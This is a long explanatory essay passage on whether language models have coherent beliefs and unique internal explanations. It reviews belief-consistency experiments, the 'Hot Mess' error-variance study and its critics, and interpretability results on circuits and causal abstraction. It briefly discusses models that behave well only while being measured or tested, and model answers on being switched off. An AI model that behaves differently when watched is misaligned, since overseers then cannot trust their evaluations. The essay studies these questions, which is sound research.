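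Critics have replied that when parts of a mind have different aims, they all lose by fighting. If one part wants to sleep and another wants to read the news all night, they could agree on a time to put the phone away. A mind whose parts cooperate in this way behaves much like a single agent. Critics also point out that a person multiplying two ten-digit numbers is perfectly coherent while doing so, which shows that a messy system can contain orderly processes. Sceptics can accept that, but they question why one such process should come to govern the whole system when training doesn't aim for it.

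The most persuasive reply is that complicated tasks require coherence, whatever kind of mind performs them, and developers are deliberately training models for longer tasks. An AI agent that spends a week repairing software will fail if it keeps changing its mind about what it is repairing. It also needs some consistent beliefs, because the repair probably won't work if the agent reads that a test failed and later acts as though the test passed.

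But this pressure applies to a process, such as one long run of a model, so the weights need not contain one set of aims or beliefs. In the formula for reinforcement learning, the output ŷ can be a week of work instead of a single reply. The reward can then penalise contradictions within that week, but it doesn't compare one run with another. Longer tasks could therefore make a model very consistent within each task, but it could still tell one user that MSG is harmful and another that it is safe.

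## Do larger models behave as if they held one set of beliefs?

A model that tells one user that MSG is harmful and another that it is safe clearly contradicts itself. Other cases are harder to judge. Suppose a model says that an event has a 60% chance of happening, then turns down a bet that would gain two points if it happens and lose one if it doesn't. Someone with that belief should accept the bet, because they would expect to gain 0.8 points on average. But the model might have a stable opinion about the event and be bad at turning it into numbers or bets, as many people are.

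Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, looked for stable opinions of this kind. They assumed that a model has a single hidden degree of belief for each case, expressed as a number, and tested whether an observer could infer that number from some of the model's answers and use it to predict the rest. This turns interpretationism into an experiment and comes close to testing the latent-state reading of coherence.

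### One hidden number behind sixteen answers

The study tested nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, on three kinds of problem. In the first, the models read a patient's details, such as age, blood pressure history and smoking, and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. The second used transcripts of Werewolf, a game in which players with secret roles try to work out who the werewolves are. The models saw what one player could see and judged whether another player was a werewolf. In the third, the models read two versions of a social science survey experiment and predicted which would produce the higher average response.

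There were 500 cases of each kind, and Smolin and Wilder put 16 prompts to each model about every case. Three asked how likely something was, as a number, a range or a point on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient. One of these left the model to decide for itself when to act. The remaining 12 described the stakes in three ways, at four levels each:

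- a threshold, such as "screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 33.3%";
- a bet that gains r points if the event occurs and loses one point otherwise;
- a rule that missing a true case costs r times as much as a false alarm.

These are the same problem in different words. Someone who believes they will win with probability p expects to gain p × r and lose 1 − p on average, so they should accept the bet when p is above 1/(r + 1). The values of r were 2, 4, 9 and 19, which give thresholds of 33.3%, 20%, 10% and 5%.

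To connect beliefs with decisions, Smolin and Wilder used a formula that economists often use for choices. For the 12 prompts with stated stakes, one version is

logit P(act) = α + β [logit(z) − logit(τ)]

where z is the hidden belief, τ is the threshold, and logit(p) is the logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p). The slope β measures how sharply the model's behaviour changes around the threshold, and the offset α measures any general tendency to act.

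Suppose that z is 0.6, the threshold is one third, the slope is 2 and there is no offset. The belief corresponds to odds of 1.5 and the threshold to odds of 0.5, so the belief's odds are three times as high. A slope of 2 squares this ratio, which makes the odds of acting 9 to 1, a probability of 0.90. If z were 0.2, the probability would be 0.20. With a slope of 10, a belief of 0.6 would make the model almost certain to act.

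The test is meaningful only if the formula is simple, because one number can encode any behaviour when the observer may decode it freely. For example, its first 16 digits could record the 16 answers. Smolin and Wilder therefore required that the model always be more likely to act when the hidden number, which represents its belief, is higher. They also assumed that the model's stated probabilities vary randomly around that number.

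### Predicting answers the observer hasn't seen

They estimated the slopes and offsets on about 80% of the cases, using some of these to decide when to stop fitting, and tested on the rest. In the main analysis, each prompt had its own slope and offset. For each test case, they inferred the belief from the three probability answers alone and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then did the reverse.

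One measure of success was the concordance index, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95. For these models, R², the share of the variation in answers that the predictions account for, was between 60% and 90%. Less capable models did much worse on both measures.

In a harder test, the researchers estimated one shared slope and offset from two ways of describing the stakes and predicted decisions under the third. They then did the same with the three kinds of problem, and finally predicted decisions where both the description and the kind of problem were new. For example, an observer might have to predict how a model would bet on a Werewolf player after seeing only how it used thresholds and costs in the other two kinds of problem. For the most capable models,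 the predictions still ranked decisions almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.6 to 0.8. They were noticeably worse for weaker models. Predictions for Werewolf also had a lower R² when the observer inferred the belief from probability answers instead of decisions.

These results count against one kind of fragmentation, in which one mechanism produces a model's stated probabilities and an unrelated one produces its decisions. If that were happening, two hidden numbers per case should predict the model's answers better than one. Smolin and Wilder added a second number for all nine models in all three domains, and the predictions were almost the same. A more flexible curve between belief and action didn't help either.

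For the best models, the answer to one question, which asked for a numerical probability, gave over 90% of the predictive performance available from all the other answers. Developers could therefore ask these models one question instead of 16. For weak models, the stated probability was a much worse predictor.

Weak models also had trouble with the stakes. Smolin and Wilder estimated the degree of belief at which a model was equally likely to act or not, and compared it with the threshold in its instructions. Of the three models they plotted, GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to the threshold. Weaker models often needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to act in an equivalent problem about thresholds or costs. They might be averse to risk, which isn't irrational in itself. Smolin and Wilder suggest that such a model can still have a degree of belief, though not necessarily in the form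 of a probability. This could also explain the model that answered 60% and refused the bet.

The evidence is better for capability than for size, because the researchers ranked the models by their scores on a general capability index, and only the three Gemma models in the study differ mainly in size. The researchers also excluded any case in which they could not read all 16 of a model's answers. This left nearly all the cases for most models, but only 63% of the Werewolf cases for Llama 3.1 70B. If the unreadable answers came mostly from cases where a model was less coherent, excluding those cases would make it look more coherent than it was.

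### Beliefs that form during reasoning

All the prompts asked the models to reason before answering, so a belief might come from that reasoning instead of existing beforehand. Smolin and Wilder tested this with Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 on 30 cases of each kind. For each case, they had the model write five passages of reasoning without committing to a number. They then had it continue from each passage five times, giving a probability each time.

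The choice of reasoning passage typically explained about half of the variation between answers about the same case. If the reasoning didn't matter, answers that followed the same passage would be no more alike than answers that followed different ones. The total variation could still be small, as it would be if all 25 answers about a patient fell between 28% and 32%.

The researchers also took 20 passages per case and gave the model all 16 prompts after each one. They predicted some answers from other answers given after the same passage, then from answers given after a different passage about the same case. Predictions across passages were clearly better than guessing, so instances of one model tend to share beliefs. Predictions within a passage were generally better, in some cases by a lot.

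This result partly supports both the view that beliefs belong to the weights and the view that they belong to the instance. The weights seem to supply a rough opinion, which the instance then revises as it reasons. The experiment didn't include the most capable models, so it can't show whether their opinions are more settled before they start reasoning.

### Agreement between one case and another

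Smolin and Wilder's problems all involve a yes/no unknown and a single decision, and they list other kinds of task as future work. They also fitted each belief separately, which is a more important limitation for whether one explanation can cover all of a model's behaviour. Their test checks whether 16 answers about a patient are consistent with one number, but not whether the numbers for different patients are consistent with each other.

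A machine could do extremely well on all of these tests without having any view of kidney disease. Like the quiz machine with its stored coin tosses, it could store a random probability for each of the 500 patients, with no relation between the numbers, and act on each one correctly however the prompt described the stakes. It would also do well on the tests with new framings and domains, because the same rule would turn each number into decisions.

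The game Werewolf makes it easy to check whether a model's probabilities are consistent with each other. In an example from Smolin and Wilder, two of eight players are werewolves. The werewolves have killed an ordinary villager, and the model sees the game from the doctor's view. Both werewolves must therefore be among the other six players, so the probabilities that each of the six is a werewolf should add up to 2. If the model gave each of them 40%, the total would be 2.4. Its bets on each player could still all match that 40%, so the single-number test would not detect the inconsistency.

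*Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) proposes a test of links between neighbouring facts. It treats a model's belief as "structured" when the model answers correctly about a fact and related ones, and uses Bayes' theorem to compare this with the possibility that the belief is isolated. For example, suppose a model would answer each of five related questions correctly 90% of the time if its belief were structured, and 50% of the time if it had only memorised the fact. If the answers are independent, five correct answers multiply the odds in favour of a structured belief by about 19. Because the method rewards accuracy as well as coherence, a model with a well-organised set of false beliefs would do badly.

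When researchers compare the related probabilities that models state, they often find that these break the rules of probability. Smolin and Wilder cite *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen and colleagues, 2026) as one example. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that models frequently violate three such rules when the answers come from separate conversations. The rules are that the probabilities of all possible outcomes should add up to 1, a more specific claim should never be more likely than a more general one, and two descriptions of the same event should get the same probability. Stronger models mostly followed these rules within a single conversation.

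This difference fits the view that beliefs belong to instances, but a simpler explanation is that a model can see its earlier answers within a conversation. If it has given three of four possible outcomes 30% each, it can work out that the last should get 10% without having held any view about it beforehand. Agreement across separate conversations is therefore better evidence that the model itself has one set of beliefs, but models are less consistent across conversations than within them.

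Beliefs should also change correctly when evidence arrives. *From Prompts to Posteriors* found that models that answered without reasoning first did not update accurately, whatever their family or year of release. Larger size may help models follow some rules of logic and probability but not others. According to *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025), earlier studies found that larger models break various such rules less often, but one of those studies found no improvement in how well beliefs about abstract propositions followed Bayes' theorem.

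### When beliefs guide action but break the rules

These failures are compatible with Smolin and Wilder's results. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin et al., 2026) distinguishes between whether a model's stated belief matches what the model does and whether it fits with the model's other probabilities.

One test of whether a belief matches behaviour is whether it contains all the information about the outcome that the model uses in its decision. For example, a model might give many patients the same 20% risk of kidney disease but screen only some of them. If the screened patients turn out to be ill more often than the others, the model's decisions must use information that its stated risk leaves out. Smolin and Wilder adapted this test for the beliefs they inferred and found that violations were small in highly capable models, averaging below 5% on their scale.

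Yamin and colleagues test the other kind of consistency with the law of iterated expectation, which requires an overall probability to equal the average of the more specific ones. Suppose a model thinks that 30% of patients smoke, that smokers have a 40% risk of a disease, and that other patients have a 10% risk. For a patient whose smoking status it doesn't know, it should put the risk at 0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 10% = 19%. If it says 30%, it breaks the rule, but it might still screen the patient, bet on the outcome and weigh the costs exactly as someone who believed the risk was 30% would. Yamin and colleagues point out that a decision-maker can hold beliefs "truthfully" even when they aren't fully consistent as probabilities.

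Whether this is good enough depends on the purpose. MASK, a 2025 test of whether models lie, compares what a model says with what it believes. Smolin and Wilder note that this assumes models have beliefs that researchers can elicit. Someone using such a test mainly needs the model to have a stable belief about the statement in question, and the results for capable models are encouraging. But a developer who wants to predict a model's answer about a new patient from its answers about others needs its beliefs about different patients to be related, and the single-number test can't establish that.

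### Errors that change from one attempt to the next

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured a different kind of consistency. They wanted to know whether advanced AI is more likely to fail by steadily pursuing the wrong goal or by being a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal at all. They gave models the same task many times and divided the error into two parts:

Error = Bias² + Variance

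Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much its attempts differ from that average. Statisticians often use this division to compare many trained copies of a model. Hägele and colleagues kept one model fixed and varied only the random choice of words and, in multiple-choice tests, the example questions in the prompt. They define error-incoherence as

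total variance ÷ total error

over a set of questions. It is 0 if the model repeats every mistake identically. It is 1 if the model is right on average and all its errors come from varying around the right answer.

The models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, with at least 30 attempts per question. The tasks included difficult science questions (GPQA), general knowledge questions (MMLU), repairs to real software (SWE-bench) and questions about a model's attitude to things like being switched off. The researchers chose one question about being disconnected as an extreme example. Claude Sonnet 4 switched between two answers to it on almost every attempt.

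The clearest result was that error-incoherence rose with the length of reasoning. This held in all these tasks when the researchers sorted questions by how long models spent on them. Harder questions usually take longer, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with more reasoning than the median for that question had much higher error-incoherence than shorter ones, although their accuracy was similar. The same was true of software repairs that took more actions.

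Giving models a larger reasoning budget, however, improved accuracy, and it slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. Long reasoning may therefore be a sign that a model is unsure, rather than the cause of its inconsistency. Averaging several attempts also reduced the variance in proportion to the number of attempts, as statistical theory predicts, but this doesn't work for actions that can't be undone.

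The results for model size were mixed. As Qwen3 models got larger, they became more accurate on MMLU at every level of difficulty. Their error-incoherence fell on easy questions but tended to rise on the hardest ones, although that trend was noisy. Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern, but Llama 3 models did not show the rise on the hardest questions. Reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than size did.

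Hägele and colleagues also trained small transformers, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a method for finding the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger models got closer to that point, but their bias fell faster than their variance. The researchers take this to mean that the models learned the right objective before they could pursue it reliably over many steps.

### How error-incoherence depends on accuracy

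The measure has a property that matters for these results. Take a single yes/no question, count a correct answer as 1 and a wrong answer as 0, and let p be the share of attempts that are correct. With squared error, the terms are

error = 1 − p
bias² = (1 − p)²
variance = p(1 − p)

and dividing variance by error leaves p. In this case, error-incoherence is simply accuracy.

| Correct attempts | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
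|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 30 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 24 of 30 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.80 |

The two models vary by the same amount, but the one that is usually right has four times the error-incoherence. Its mistakes are departures from its usual answer, while most of the other model's error comes from repeating the same mistake. The definition is meant to capture this difference, but the word "incoherence" can easily suggest that the better model is more confused.

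For each unit test in SWE-bench, error-incoherence equals the model's pass rate, because Hägele and colleagues score the tests as pass or fail and use squared error. Over a set of tests, it is an average of the pass rates weighted by how often the model fails each test, so it can differ from overall accuracy. Suppose a model has an overall pass rate of half on ten tests. If it passes each test on half of its attempts, its error-incoherence is 0.5. If it always passes five tests and always fails the other five, its error-incoherence is 0.

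On questions with four options, wrong answers can also vary. With squared error, a model that is right 20% of the time has an error-incoherence of 0.20 if it always makes the same mistake, and about 0.47 if it spreads its mistakes evenly over the other three options. For multiple-choice questions, the paper's main measure uses KL divergence, which compares probability distributions through their logarithms. If a model picks one of two options, and zero probabilities are replaced by tiny ones as in the paper, this measure is about 0.25 for the model with six correct answers and almost 1 for the model with 24. It still rises with accuracy but no longer equals it.

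The connection is looser still in the main results for Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, because those models gave a probability for every option. A model that assigned the right answer a probability of 80% every time, and never changed its other probabilities, would have some error but no variance, so its error-incoherence would be 0.

This dependence can't explain the main finding about reasoning length. Models were less accurate on questions that required longer reasoning. Lower accuracy alone would tend to reduce error-incoherence, but error-incoherence rose on these questions. Longer and shorter attempts at the same question also differed in error-incoherence, even though their accuracy was similar.

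Error-incoherence can rise when a model improves, which weakens the finding about size on hard questions. If a small model always gives the same wrong answer to a yes/no question, its error-incoherence is 0. If a larger one gets the question right six times in 30, its error-incoherence is 0.20. Some of the rise on the hardest questions could reflect partial success of this kind. On easy questions, a large model may get almost everything right and repeat its few remaining mistakes, so its error-incoherence can fall as its accuracy increases. Some of those mistakes could be correct answers marked wrong, because the analysis assumes the answer key has no errors.

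### Criticism and replies

In the most prominent criticism, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM made the related objection that the paper switches between its technical definition of incoherence and the word's ordinary meaning. Under the technical definition, a model with tiny variance and even tinier bias would count as extremely incoherent even though it hardly ever went wrong, and a broken model that always gave the same output would count as perfectly coherent. He also thought that the results for model size were mixed at best, and that a small model's failure to imitate an optimisation method is weak evidence about whether a much more powerful system would have harmful goals.

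One of the paper's authors replied in the comments that the term had caused a lot of confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as more precise. The author distinguished this from how often a model makes errors and from whether its errors within one transcript agree, neither of which the study measured. Hägele and colleagues later revised their blog post, which now calls the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence "inconsistent" and presents the result about long tasks as the most robust.

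Sohl-Dickstein, another author, apologised for the quality of the original post but defended the paper. He argued that two of its three comparisons show a clear positive relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence. However, one of those two is his survey of people's opinions, and the other is the experiment with very small transformers. Only the third tested ordinary language models, and its results were mixed. His claim that greater intelligence doesn't consistently make errors more coherent is better supported.

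Sohl-Dickstein also argued that a model secretly pursuing its own goal would consistently produce the wrong outcome, so its failures would appear as bias. But RobertM pointed out, in an exchange with another commenter, that such a model can look friendly while researchers are measuring it. So, as with conditional personas, low bias on these tasks is good evidence only about similar situations.

*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* questions the finding about reasoning length. Perhaps a short argument can make only one or two answers to a question look plausible, while a longer one can make several look plausible. If so, the pattern would come from the questions, not the models. A developer could still treat unusually long reasoning as a warning, but this possibility and the results with larger reasoning budgets both give reason to doubt that length itself causes the inconsistency.

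Variable errors can also have several causes. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* suggests that a model may lose track of important information during a long task, fail to look for information it needs, or understand the situation and still choose badly. It predicts that the first is the most common and proposes repeating the important information just before the decision. If the model then acts correctly, it had the right goal but had lost access to information it needed. This resembles the taxi model, which had the right map and made fewer illegal turns when researchers strengthened its position signal. Nobody has yet reported the results of this repetition test on the failures in Hägele and colleagues' data.

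### How both findings can be true

Smolin and Wilder measured whether a model's answers to different questions about a case agree, while Hägele and colleagues measured how much of the error comes from differences between attempts at the same task. One model can do well on the first measure and badly on the second, so the findings are compatible even though capable models seem coherent in the first study and incoherent in the second.

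For example, the model with a belief of 0.6 has a threshold of one third and a slope of 2, so it acts on 90% of attempts. If acting is the correct answer, it will be right on 27 of 30 attempts on average, and its error-incoherence will be 0.9. Yet one steady belief and one simple rule describe everything it does. An observer who knew both could predict how often it would go wrong and how that rate would change if the stakes did, but not which attempts would be wrong.

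Smolin and Wilder's measures are also fairly insensitive to variation between attempts. The concordance index compares different cases, so a model that gives one patient a risk of about 5% and another about 80% will usually rank them correctly even if each figure changes by several points. But the same small change can alter a decision when the figure is near a threshold. In a task with many such decisions in a row, small variations have many chances to change the outcome, which may partly explain why errors vary more on long tasks.

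A model can also have low error-incoherence without holding one set of beliefs. The small models Bertolazzi and colleagues studied calculated 5 + 8 correctly every time, but usually accepted a worked solution that gave the answer as 16 in both places it appeared. A model that did this on every attempt would have an error-incoherence of 0, because it would always make the same mistake. It would still treat 5 + 8 as 13 when calculating and accept 16 when checking a solution. Error-incoherence therefore can't show whether a model has one set of beliefs.

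Researchers could use the branching experiment to study both kinds of consistency together. They could take a task on which a model's answers vary, save its reasoning at several points, and ask related questions after each saved passage. If the answers agreed after any given passage but changed from one passage to another, the model would be forming a coherent belief on each attempt but reaching different conclusions. If the answers disagreed even after the same passage, the model would not hold a single belief even within that attempt.

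## Can interpretability identify a single account inside a large model?

Even if all of a model's answers fitted one set of beliefs, the network might produce them in some other way. For example, the logical function exclusive-or outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs, A and B, is 1. One circuit could compute it as "A or B, but not both", and another as "A without B, or B without A". The table gives the intermediate values each circuit would use.

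| A | B | A or B | Both | A without B | B without A | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These circuits give the same outputs for all four possible inputs, so nobody can distinguish them by their outputs alone. But damaging them causes different errors. If the "both" signal sticks at 0, its circuit wrongly outputs 1 when A and B are both 1. If the "A without B" signal sticks at 0, its circuit wrongly outputs 0 when only A is 1.

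An account of a model's internals therefore needs evidence from interventions on the model's activations as well as from its outputs. It also needs to cover many behaviours. The account tested in the banana experiment passed an intervention test, but it did not explain how Claude recalls a banana's colour. The explanations of the parts also have to combine into an explanation of the whole. Someone who understood the taxi model's map and its compass separately would still not have predicted its illegal turns, which came from interference between the intersection features.

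### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether only one explanation would meet the field's usual standards. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute exclusive-or. It was small enough for them to check every possible circuit.

In the circuit-first approach, one of the two ways researchers usually explain a network, they look for a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour on its own, then work out what each neuron in it computes. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that computed exclusive-or perfectly. Each had about 536 consistent interpretations as logic gates on average, for a total of roughly 45,500 explanations.

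The algorithm-first approach starts with a possible algorithm and looks for neurons that could be carrying it out. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, with some for each. Every match passed an intervention test, in which copying the relevant activations from one input to another changed the output as the algorithm predicted.

A single neuron can support several interpretations. Suppose a neuron has two inputs, A and B, and its activation is 0 when both are 0, 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 1 when both are 1. Someone who treats anything above 0.25 as "on" will conclude that the neuron computes "A or B", while someone who uses a cut-off of 0.75 will conclude that it computes "A and B". Each choice then permits different interpretations of the next layer.

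As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit-first explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number, but the effect levelled off at about four functions. Choosing the simplest explanation didn't narrow them down to one either.

These totals overstate the number of meaningfully different explanations. Two circuits count separately even if they differ only by one connection that has no effect, or if they implement the same algorithm in different neurons. But the network also matched two different algorithms, which is a problem under any method of counting. The networks are tiny, and large language models may not have the same difficulty. Méloux and colleagues think that anyone who expects it to disappear at scale should show why. They still found 3,209 valid circuits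 in the last layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s.

### When the map does the work

The algorithm-first approach relies on causal abstraction. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if the network's states can be mapped to the algorithm's variables so that corresponding interventions on the two have matching effects.

Suppose a sentence introduces Juana and Kristi, and then Kristi gives a mango to someone. A language model should continue with "Juana". A simple algorithm for this has one variable, whether the giver was introduced first or second, and outputs the other person's name. To test it, researchers run the model on this sentence and on another where the giver was introduced first. They then copy the part of the activations thought to hold the variable from the other sentence's run into the original's. If the algorithm is right, the model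 should now complete the original sentence with "Kristi". The share of such tests in which the model's output matches the algorithm's is called interchange intervention accuracy.

Researchers usually have to train the map that locates the variable. Most assume that it is linear, so that the variable corresponds to certain directions in the activations. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a restriction, any network that solves a task matches any algorithm for it perfectly. Their proof makes a few further assumptions:

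- the possible inputs form a list, even if it is infinitely long;
- every layer preserves all the differences between inputs;
- every layer has some activations that would lead to each possible output;
- the network has enough room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

The assumptions hold at least approximately for many language models. If a layer preserves everything about the input, a complicated enough map can compute the value the algorithm's variable should have. If the layer's activations can also lead to any output, the map can turn a changed value into activations that produce the right answer. The match then reveals almost nothing about how the network does the task, because the map carries out the algorithm itself.

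Sutter and colleagues showed that this also happens in practice, using language models with 31 to 410 million parameters and the task about who received the mango. With a flexible map, they reached 100% accuracy on untrained models with random weights. The largest model began to solve the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but a map with eight layers matched it to the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage of training. The accuracy of linear maps followed the model's actual ability more closely.

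Smolin and Wilder avoided a similar problem by keeping the decoding of a model's hidden beliefs simple. This would also work here if the length of an account included the length of the map. An eight-layer map trained for one task would make the account much longer, and if every task needed its own map, the claim that one account covers them all would be much weaker.

Testing the map on new cases also helps. Its accuracy was low on sentences containing names it had not seen in training, apparently because it had learned something about particular names instead of the model's general method. Sutter and colleagues conclude that generalisation should be crucial to this kind of research, but they know of no principled way to decide how complex a map may be. Allowing only linear maps doesn't fully solve the problem, because there is good evidence that models store some concepts nonlinearly.

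### A circuit and the only circuit

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) describes a related gap between what experiments show and what researchers conclude from them. It uses the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions. The lowest rung is about which things occur together, the next about what happens when someone changes something, and the highest about what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different.

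If a probe can predict from a model's activations whether the model will refuse a request, this shows only that the activations correlate with refusal. If researchers change the activations and the model refuses more often, they have found a way to cause refusal, but not necessarily the only mechanism behind it. A model could have two circuits, each sufficient to make it refuse. Switching on one of them would produce refusals, but switching it off would leave the model refusing as before, because the other would still work.

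Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and judged that about half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supported. This is a rough estimate, because they inferred each claim's strength partly from verbs such as "encodes", which researchers may have used loosely. Overclaiming matters for safety because a developer who believes that a model has only one refusal mechanism may conclude that disabling or strengthening it determines how the model will behave, and be wrong about prompts that trigger a second one.

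### Does the account have to be unique?

It may not matter if several accounts fit a model. Méloux and colleagues point out that classical mechanics has two formulations, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions. Physicists use whichever is more convenient. A developer can do the same with two accounts of a model if they predict the same outputs for all inputs and the same effects for all interventions.

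This seems right, and the coherence requirement can allow for it. It requires one account to explain everything the model does, which is possible even if another account does so equally well. But the two accounts have to agree about untested cases as well as tested ones. An account on which the model always refuses harmful requests is not equivalent to one on which it refuses them only when being tested, even if both fit every test so far.

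How much the evidence must establish also depends on the goal. Joshi and colleagues suggest that finding a group of directions that together contain some related concepts may be enough to steer a model's behaviour. Editing one fact without affecting others requires separating the individual concepts within that group.

Sutter and colleagues' result is therefore more worrying than Méloux and colleagues'. A network that fits 45,000 explanations at least has an explanation, and further interventions might rule out many of the others. But if a flexible map can make an algorithm fit a network with random weights, then a fit to a trained network is no evidence that the network uses that algorithm.

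### How hard it is to find a circuit

Even if any one of several circuits would do, researchers still have to find one. A network with 300 neurons has 2³⁰⁰ subsets of neurons, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, though a clever method might avoid trying them all. In *The computational complexity of circuit discovery for inner interpretability* (2024), Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham studied whether such methods exist for networks in which each layer simply feeds the next.

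They proved that many natural questions about circuits are intractable, including how to find the smallest circuit that is enough to produce a behaviour. Most computer scientists believe that no method can solve problems of this type quickly in every case. Many of these questions stay hard even when some feature of the network or the circuit is small, and for many it is also hard to guarantee an answer close to the best one.

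Less ambitious tasks are easier, such as finding a circuit with at least one component it can't do without. Researchers can remove components one at a time until the output changes, then put the last one back. With 300 neurons, this takes at most 300 attempts for a given input. But the resulting circuit may contain many components it doesn't need, and it may fail on other inputs.

Méloux and colleagues explain that, in practice, researchers avoid the full search by scoring components individually. This can miss a mechanism that has a backup. If either of two neurons can do a job, removing one has no effect, so both may score zero and a method that keeps only high-scoring components will discard them.

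Like the results about checking beliefs for consistency, these proofs concern only the worst case. But they are another reason a failed search doesn't show that a model has no short account.

### Explanations that combine

One response is to look for ways to divide a network into parts that are easy to describe and put back together. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms et al., 2026) sets out a mathematical framework for this. It separates a model's syntax (a diagram of its components and their connections) from its semantics (the functions those components compute). An interpretation has to connect both to terms that people understand, and a component's place in the diagram must lead to the same explanation as the function it computes.

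This rules out some bad explanations, but it still allows "this component computes a mathematical function." Gauderis and colleagues therefore require that someone be able to reconstruct each component's function from its explanation, to within an agreed error ε. If all the reconstructions are exact, connecting them as in the diagram reproduces the behaviour of the whole model. Small errors may prevent this because they can grow from one component to the next. If ten components in a row each double any error they receive, an error of 0.001 grows to about 1.

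Among the explanations that are faithful enough, they prefer the shortest. They measure length as

L(wiring) + sum of L(component) + L(interpretation)

where each L is a number of bits and the last term is the cost of putting the components' functions into human terms. They prove that this total is never less than the length of the shortest description of the explanation, so reducing it lowers an upper limit on how long the explanation has to be.

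Suppose describing part of a network as a single block takes 1,000 bits. Describing it as smaller components takes 600 bits, plus 100 for the wiring between them, which saves 300 bits. By Gauderis and colleagues' criterion, the split gives a shorter explanation overall only if explaining the new components in human terms takes at most 300 bits more than explaining the original block. A split could fail this test by replacing one familiar concept with several unfamiliar ones.

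The framework clarifies what a single account would have to achieve, but the paper contains no experiments, and nobody has an objective measure of how much effort an explanation takes a human reader to understand. Letting researchers redraw the diagram is also risky. For practical use, Gauderis and colleagues relax their rule so that a new diagram only has to match the old model's overall behaviour approximately. One exclusive-or circuit could then replace the other if its description were shorter. The result would explain the redrawn model well, but might be wrong about what happens when part of the original breaks.

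### Explanations precise enough to calculate with

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants explanations that people can use to estimate properties of a model, such as how often it fails. ARC compares such an estimate with one made by running the model on random inputs, using the same amount of computation. If random testing is more accurate, the explanation has left out something important.

Such estimates would be most useful for rare failures. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton of ARC tested several methods on small transformers. Some extrapolated from the model's internal activity, and others searched for inputs that would produce the rare output. Both kinds did better than random testing, but the search methods did better than extrapolating from the model's internals.

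ARC also wants to know whether surprising behaviour always has an explanation. In *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025), Eric Neyman considers reversible circuits on 3n bits, in which every input has a different output. Some of these circuits never turn an input that ends in n zeros into an output that ends in n zeros. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros, and in a random circuit each has about a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of producing an output that does too, so about 2ⁿ of them should. When n is 10, the expected number is about 1,000, and the chance of none is less than 1 in 10⁴⁰⁰.

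ARC conjectures that every circuit with this property has a reasonably short explanation, which a fast checking procedure could use to distinguish the circuit from nearly all random ones. Nobody has proved it. If something similar were true of trained networks, very regular behaviour would always have an explanation, but a single explanation might not cover all the regularities.

In January 2026, ARC released AlgZoo, a collection of very small networks, as a challenge to anyone hoping to understand models completely. Some of the networks read a list of numbers and output the position of the second largest. Hilton reported that the largest network ARC more or less fully understood had 32 parameters and handled lists of three numbers. Despite a lot of effort, ARC had not fully understood one with 432 parameters, which handled lists of ten.

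### A shared workspace inside Claude

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) aimed for a less complete understanding of a much larger model. According to global workspace theory in neuroscience, the brain has many specialised processes that work separately, and information becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning when it enters a workspace that all of them can read. Gurnee and colleagues looked for something similar in Claude, mainly in Sonnet 4.5.

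They began with a tool called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. For each layer, it calculates

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_layer

where h_layer is the model's activations at that layer and h_final is its activations at the last layer, at the same point in the text or later. J therefore measures how a small change in the layer affects what the model is about to say, averaged over 1,000 prompts. From this, the researchers derived a pattern of activations for each word in the model's vocabulary that makes the model more inclined to say it, now or later. They call the set of activations made by combining a few of these patterns, usually no more than 25, the J-space.

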